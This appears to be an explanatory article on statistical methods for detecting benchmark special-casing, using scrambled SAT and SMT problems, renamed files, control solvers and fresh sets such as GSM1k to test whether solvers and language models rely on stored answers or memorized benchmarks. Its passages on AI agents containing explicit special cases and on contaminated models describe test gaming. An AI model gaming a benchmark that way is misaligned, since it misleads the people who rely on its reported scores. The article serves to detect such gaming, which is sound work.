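A SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", about variables that are each either true or false. A solver has to find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist. Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, scrambled such problems by renumbering the variables, reordering the clauses, and flipping variables, which means swapping "true" and "false" for a variable throughout the file. None of these changes affects whether a solution exists.

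Earlier scramblers had shuffled everything completely, but Biere and Heule wanted to control the amount. Their program gives the item at position i in a list of n items the value

i + w × n × d

where d is a random number between 0 and 1, and then sorts the list by these values. If w is 0, nothing moves. If w is 0.01 and the list has 1,000 clauses, a clause can overtake only those less than 10 places ahead of it. Larger values of w bring the result closer to a complete shuffle.

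They chose seven of the best solvers from the 2017 SAT Competition, each from a different group of developers, and ran them on 849 problems from the 2016 and 2017 competitions. Each problem came in 20 versions, the original and 19 scrambled ones, and the solvers had 5,000 seconds for each. The 118,860 runs took more than 12 years of processor time. These are the results for the 350 problems in the main track of 2017:

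| Solver | Originals solved | Average over all 20 versions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple LCM Dist | 208 | 203.9 | 4.0 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 184 | 183.0 | 3.0 |
| COMiniSatPS Pulsar | 181 | 180.9 | 2.6 |
| CaDiCaL | 180 | 175.2 | 5.4 |
| tch_glucose3 | 172 | 172.0 | 4.1 |
| Glucose 4.1 | 171 | 172.1 | 4.4 |
| glu_vc | 165 | 160.0 | 3.2 |

The number of problems solved typically varied by three to five, or about one percentage point, from one version to another. Scrambling usually lowered the score, but Glucose solved 10 more problems than usual when Biere and Heule shuffled the clauses within a window of 10%. Researchers often present 10 extra solved problems as proof that a new technique works, so Biere and Heule suggest first checking whether scrambling produces a similar gain. Lighter scrambling didn't reliably have a smaller effect. Maple LCM Dist did no better when variables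 moved within a 1% window than within a 100% window.

The ranking changed much less than the scores. Maple LCM Dist came first and glu_vc last in all 20 versions, and only solvers in between swapped places. In the 2016 track for practical applications, however, the winner depended on the scrambling and the scoring rule. If scrambling affects most solvers that don't special-case the benchmark by similar amounts, a solver whose score drops much more than the others' is worth checking for special-casing.

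### Why honest solvers depend on the order of the file

A SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out the consequences, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. At the start it has no basis for choosing among the variables, so it may follow their order in the file. In practical problems this order often reflects the structure of the original problem, so following it leads to good first guesses. Early solvers also always guessed "false" first, which suited the way people usually write such problems. Flipping half the variables removed this advantage by making the guesses effectively random. Newer solvers restart often and reuse the last value they tried for each variable, so flipping affects them much less.

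SMT solvers have a similar weakness. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that solvers usually break ties between equally good choices by the order of the declarations and assertions. A different choice starts a different search, which can take exponentially more or less time.

The SAT competitions learned this from experience. Le Berre and Simon (2005), in *Fifty-Five Solvers in Vancouver*, their report on the 2004 competition, write that the organizers had introduced shuffling to prevent cheating. They then noticed that one solver could get very different results on two shuffled copies of the same problem. Competitors also complained that their solvers worked much better on the original industrial problems. In 2004 the organizers therefore ran every industrial problem in its original form and in two shuffled forms. These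 are the numbers solved by five of the solvers:

| Solver | Original | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OepirC | 38 | 28 | 29 |
| Forklift | 31 | 24 | 26 |
| zchaff_rand | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| CirCUsH1 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Jerusat 1.3 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Le Berre and Simon concluded that the drops after shuffling were "not a matter of cheating" and came from the way related clauses and variables sit close together in real problems. OepirC lost a quarter of its successes, and CirCUsH1 lost an even larger share, although its developers had described it well enough to compete for a prize. The drops for OepirC and Forklift could raise suspicion of stored answers because neither solver had been fully described. A non-disclosure agreement limited what OepirC's developers could publish, and Forklift's developers had declined to publish a detailed description. Le Berre and Simon also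 found that better solvers were more sensitive to shuffling, so a test with a weak control solver can underestimate how large an innocent drop can be.

The competitions later stopped scrambling problems. Biere and Heule know of no attempt to cheat by storing a hash of each problem, and point out that competitions now require solvers to supply solutions or proofs, which makes such cheating very difficult. They think something similar can happen by accident when developers adjust a solver's settings until it solves as many published problems as possible, because the settings may then store good decisions for those problems.

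### How unstable SMT solvers are

Weber wanted scrambling to leave solving times unchanged. Later researchers have measured how far honest SMT solvers fall short of this, a problem they call instability. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) studied 17,043 problems from six projects that use the SMT solver Z3 to prove programs correct. The researchers made 60 variants of each problem by shuffling the assertions, 60 by renaming and 60 by changing the solver's random seed, and limited each run to 60 seconds. They called a problem unstable if Z3's success rate on its variants was clearly between 5% and 95%, or if the three kinds of change led to different verdicts.

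With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the problems were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project. Shuffling revealed the most instability. In that project, 36.9% of the unstable problems showed up only under shuffling and 6.8% only under renaming, so a tester who only renames will underestimate how unstable a solver is. Zhou and colleagues also raised the time limit to 150 seconds, but this helped little, and many problems remained unstable.

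Small changes to the solver had similar effects. Between two versions of Z3, 285 problems went from stable to unstable, and Zhou and colleagues traced 115 of them to an edit that added eight lines and deleted two. The edit changed the order in which Z3 arranged parts of a formula. It contained no code for recognizing particular problems, but the projects' developers had written their proofs with older versions of Z3 and had come to depend on the old order.

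In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured how much the solving times of Z3 and another solver, cvc5, varied across 60,000 shuffled problem files. They divided the standard deviation of the times by their average, and called a problem unstable if this ratio was at least 1 with 95% confidence. When some runs timed out, they used success rates instead. For Z3, 5% of randomly chosen competition problems were unstable, compared with 14% of hard ones and 29% of hard problems from model checking, which tests whether a program can reach an error state. Problems with longer average solving times also had higher ratios. Even without special-casing, a benchmark of hard problems will therefore tend to produce larger changes than an easy one.

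The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) reports that reordering groups of assertions changed solving times by more than 25%, but often did not change the time needed to show that a problem had no solution. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) finds that the effect of equivalent rewrites on realistic problems depends strongly on the solver and the benchmark.

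Developers may eventually remove much of this instability. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) attributes 78% of it in existing sets of verification problems to irrelevant statements in the input. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues) suspects that fixable engineering faults often cause it. *Sundance* (2026) still describes it as unsolved. No single threshold for an acceptable drop will suit every solver and benchmark, and the threshold depends first on what the tester changed.

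### When only a file name changes

If a program is deterministic and a tester changes only the name of a file, any repeatable change in the output shows that the program reads the name, even if it occurs on only one problem in a thousand. The tester doesn't need a control solver, because a file's name doesn't affect the problem inside it.

The tester should first run the program on the original benchmark several times, since its results can vary even if it makes no random choices. Maple LCM Dist, for instance, switches to a different strategy after 2,500 seconds, so running it on a slightly slower computer can change its result. Running times always vary a little, so a drop in speed must exceed the differences between identical runs. The 15% drop in the Quack test would be convincing if repeated runs under one name differed by 1%, but not if they differed by 20%.

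A repeatable change after renaming doesn't show why the program reads the name. The program might use the file's extension to choose a format, or look up a setting that the user saved for that file.

### When the form of the problem changes

Take an invented example in which a solver gets 90 of 100 originals right but only 60 of their scrambled variants. It fails 32 variants whose originals it solved, and solves 2 whose originals it failed. The other 66 problems have the same result in both forms, so they say nothing about the direction of the change. If scrambling made no difference on average, each of the 34 changed results would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, compares the losses b with the gains c:

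z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √34 ≈ 5.1

Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result significant. A split as uneven as 32 to 2 would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million tests.

Pairing each original with its own variant makes the test more sensitive, because hard problems tend to be hard in both forms. Suppose another solver gets 180 of 200 originals right but only 168 of the variants. It solves 14 problems only in their original form and 2 only as variants. McNemar's test gives a z of 3.0. A test that treated the two sets as unrelated would give only 1.8, and the tester would miss the drop.

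However, McNemar's test can reject only the hypothesis that scrambling makes no difference. The 2004 competition showed that scrambling can hurt a solver that does no special-casing, so the tester still has to find out how much of the 30-point drop has other causes. Suppose a control solver of similar strength loses 18 of the same problems and gains 3, a drop of 15 points. The suspected solver's drop is then 15 points larger than the control's. The two drops have standard errors of 5.0 and 4.3 points, so their difference has a standard error of √(5.0² + 4.3²), or about 6.6, and a z of about 2.3. The suspected solver still looks unusual, but the evidence is much weaker than the original z of 5.1 suggested.

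The control solver should be about as good as the suspected program, since a program that solves only 10% of the originals can't lose more than 10 points. It should also work in a similar way. Several controls are better than one, because they show how much the drop varies among solvers that don't special-case the benchmark.

The original problems can also be compared with many scrambles of them. If the original is just another arrangement, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the scrambles' scores, so with 19 scrambles it has a one-in-20 chance of coming first. In Zhou and colleagues' data, originals behaved like ordinary variants, with solving times mostly within 50% of the variants' median. The industrial SAT problems of 2004 didn't, because their original order made them easier to solve.

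CaDiCaL, which Biere wrote, solved 154 of the 299 application problems from 2016 in their original form and an average of 145.8 over all 20 versions, and no scrambled version beat the original. By itself, that result would be on the border of significance. But Biere and Heule tested seven solvers on three sets of problems, and the original should come first by luck in about one of those 21 comparisons. The usual corrections for multiple tests would require a probability below 0.05/21 for the most extreme result, which a ranking can't reach with fewer than 420 scrambles.

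The other six solvers lost an average of 3.3 problems on the 2016 set, so CaDiCaL's loss of 8.2 was 4.9 more than theirs. On the 2017 problems, CaDiCaL lost 3.3 more than the average of the others. Most of its extra loss in 2016 therefore looks like ordinary sensitivity. Biere and Heule noticed that the solvers in general were more robust on the 2017 problems. They suggest that developers had tuned their solvers on the 2016 set, but add that the difference could be a coincidence.

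### How many problems a small special case takes to find

Suppose a program has stored answers for a tenth of the benchmark, and its fallback would solve 60% of those problems anyway. Scrambling that defeats the key lowers the score by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6), or 4 points. Suppose also that scrambling flips some results for innocent reasons, turning 5% of all problems from solved to unsolved and another 5% the other way. The tester then sees about 9% losses and 5% gains. With n pairs of problems, the expected value of McNemar's z is

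0.04n / √(0.14n) ≈ 0.107 × √n

This reaches 1.96 at about 340 pairs. But that is only the average, so a tester with 340 pairs would miss the special case about half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the tester needs about 690. The number rises steeply as the drop gets smaller:

| True drop caused by the special case | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 30 points | about 35 |
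| 10 points | about 160 |
| 4 points | about 690 |
| 2 points | about 2,400 |
| 1 point | about 8,600 |

Many benchmarks are too small for the lower rows. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games. Making more variants of each original helps only partly, because an honest solver may still have been lucky or unlucky on the originals. If the innocent flips come from problems that an honest solver solves half the time, using ten variants of each original reduces the number of originals needed from about 690 to about 470.

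### What a significant drop is evidence for

A significance test asks how often chance would produce a drop this large if the change made no difference. The tester really wants to know which cause would make such a drop most likely. Imagine 1,000 AI agents, of which 50 contain explicit special cases, 250 have memorized parts of the benchmark and 700 have done neither. Suppose that a drop of at least 10 points after renaming occurs in 80% of the first group, 20% of the second and 10% of the third, where it comes only from honest sensitivity to names. The tester then gives the agents that dropped a set of fresh problems of equal difficulty:

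| Cause | Agents | Drop after renaming | Also drop on fresh problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit special case | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Memorized benchmark | 250 | 50 | 30 |
| Neither | 700 | 70 | about 1 |

(The last column assumes that 80%, 60% and 2% of the remaining agents drop again.) An agent with special cases is eight times as likely to drop after renaming as an honest one, so the drop is evidence of special-casing. But only 40 of the 160 agents that dropped contain special cases, because honest agents are far more common. The fresh problems eliminate nearly all the honest agents but can't distinguish special cases from memorization. To tell those two apart, the tester has to read the code or study which changes cause the drop.

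A larger drop doesn't necessarily prove special-casing. The C compiler's 97-point gap came from a table of answers, but the SQL program's 65-point gap came from features that didn't work together, and chance can't plausibly explain either gap. Even proven special-casing doesn't establish intent, since automatic tuning can produce it without anyone planning it.

### Matching fresh problems to old ones

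With fresh problems, a drop means little until the tester has shown that they are as easy as the originals. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this unusually thoroughly. They wanted to know whether language models had memorized GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, so they paid people to write a similar set, GSM1k, without any help from AI:

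1. They showed each writer three GSM8k problems and asked for a new one that took the same number of steps.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage.
3. After a further quality check, they removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. This left 1,205.

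They then tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k seemed slightly easier if anything, though the group was too small to detect a small difference in difficulty. The control solvers were GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8k. Each scored about the same on both sets, but both models are poor at arithmetic and solve too few problems of either kind for their scores to be much evidence of relative difficulty.

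The largest drops were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new GSM1k problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. These leading models can serve as stronger controls than GPT-2, and their results support the view that the new set wasn't harder.

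For a model that solves about 70% of both sets, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 4 points in either direction. An 8-point drop therefore stands out from chance, but a 3-point drop in a single model doesn't. This is why Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the pattern across a family of models. They also found that models more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorization is one of several causes. The models could still reason, since Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

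A fresh set is a new sample of problems, which adds a source of error that scrambling avoids. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, simulated this error by drawing 10,000 random samples, with repetition, from the 500 problems in the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition. The official winner came first in only 38% of the samples. After a correction for multiple tests, 17 of the 29 solvers were statistically tied for first place. This method, bootstrapping, can also put a margin of error on the difference between a public set and a fresh one.

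### Results for newer models

Several recent studies estimate whether a model has seen a benchmark, but such an estimate doesn't show how much the model's score depends on having seen it. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates about 90% contamination for Gemini 3 Pro on a set of tax-law questions and about 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini also scored higher (94.85% against 85.66%), but it is a newer model and may be better at tax law, and the paper warns against inferring a cause.

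*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) tested seven models in many languages for signs of contamination, using the usual 5% threshold. It flagged 67.9% of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, and 45.5% on MGSM, a translated version of GSM8k. A 5% threshold should flag about 5% of clean combinations by mistake, so these rates are far too high to be due to chance. On the translation benchmark Flores, the same test flagged only 1.2%, although earlier methods had flagged all seven models. So two methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same benchmark, and neither measures how many points a model gained.

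On the disguised SWE-bench Verified in Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's score dropped by 8.4 points, which gives a z of about 2.7 even if the tester ignores the pairing. GPT-5.4 mini's score dropped by 11.2 points on the old tasks and by zero on the 110 newer tasks, which act as a control. On the same rough calculation, the drop of zero has a margin of error of 10 points, and the difference between the two drops has a z of about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold. A paired test might well put it over the threshold, but that requires the result for each task. Lehmann and Vahdati gave 95% intervals for their game-playing agents, which show how large or small the true effect could be as well as whether it is significant.

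Some fresh sets are made with less care than GSM1k. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used new items to test whether language models rely on memory or on superficial cues when they judge if one sentence follows from another. Two language models wrote the items, and in most cases a single volunteer checked each one. Items without the cues also tended to be longer, so a difference in scores could partly reflect length. The study found no link between a model's exposure to the benchmarks and its robustness. This is evidence, according to the paper, that memorization isn't the main explanation, but not proof that the models hadn't seen the benchmarks.

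The cleanest control is a copy of the same model that never saw the benchmark. *Hubble* (2025) trained language models with and without test items in their training data. On one of its new test sets, the models trained without the items scored close to 0%, while those trained with them scored over 50%, even on examples that the researchers had never inserted. The inserted items had apparently taught the models how to do the task. Comparing scores on inserted and fresh items would therefore miss much of what these models gained from seeing the benchmark.

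### Why a drop of zero doesn't clear a program

A drop of zero has a margin of error. If a solver loses 5 of 100 problems after scrambling and gains 5 others, the measured drop is zero, but the true drop could be as high as 6 points. A program with stored answers for 15% of the benchmark and a fallback that solves 60% of those problems would lose 6 points. The result therefore makes a larger drop unlikely, but it doesn't show that the program has no special cases.

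The change may also have been too weak to affect the key. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) replaced the names in code with meaningless ones and warns that a model may tolerate such a change even when it has memorized the code. For logic problems, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a program that sorts and renames the parts of an SMT problem into a standard form. It was meant to make solvers more consistent, and it did so for both Z3 and cvc5 on every group of problems they tested. They also shuffled and renamed each of 4,461 sampled problems in ten ways. Their program reduced all ten versions to a single form in 87% of cases, compared with 12% for Weber's. A solver that special-cases the benchmark could use the same form as its key, and that kind of scrambling would then cause no drop on most of those problems.

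A strong model can show no drop even if it has seen the benchmark. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had kept GSM8k out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that the model was good enough to solve the new problems anyway.

Finally, a program may show no drop because it saw the supposedly fresh questions in training too. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested XLM-R-large, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 99.8% on the English development questions of a standard benchmark and 100% on the test questions, so a tester who compared the two would find no drop. In African languages for which the researchers had found no contamination, it scored 52.3%. Part of that difference may be because the model knows those languages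 less well. But the perfect test score is consistent with the model having seen both sets in training, although the researchers couldn't confirm this because its documentation doesn't list the training data.
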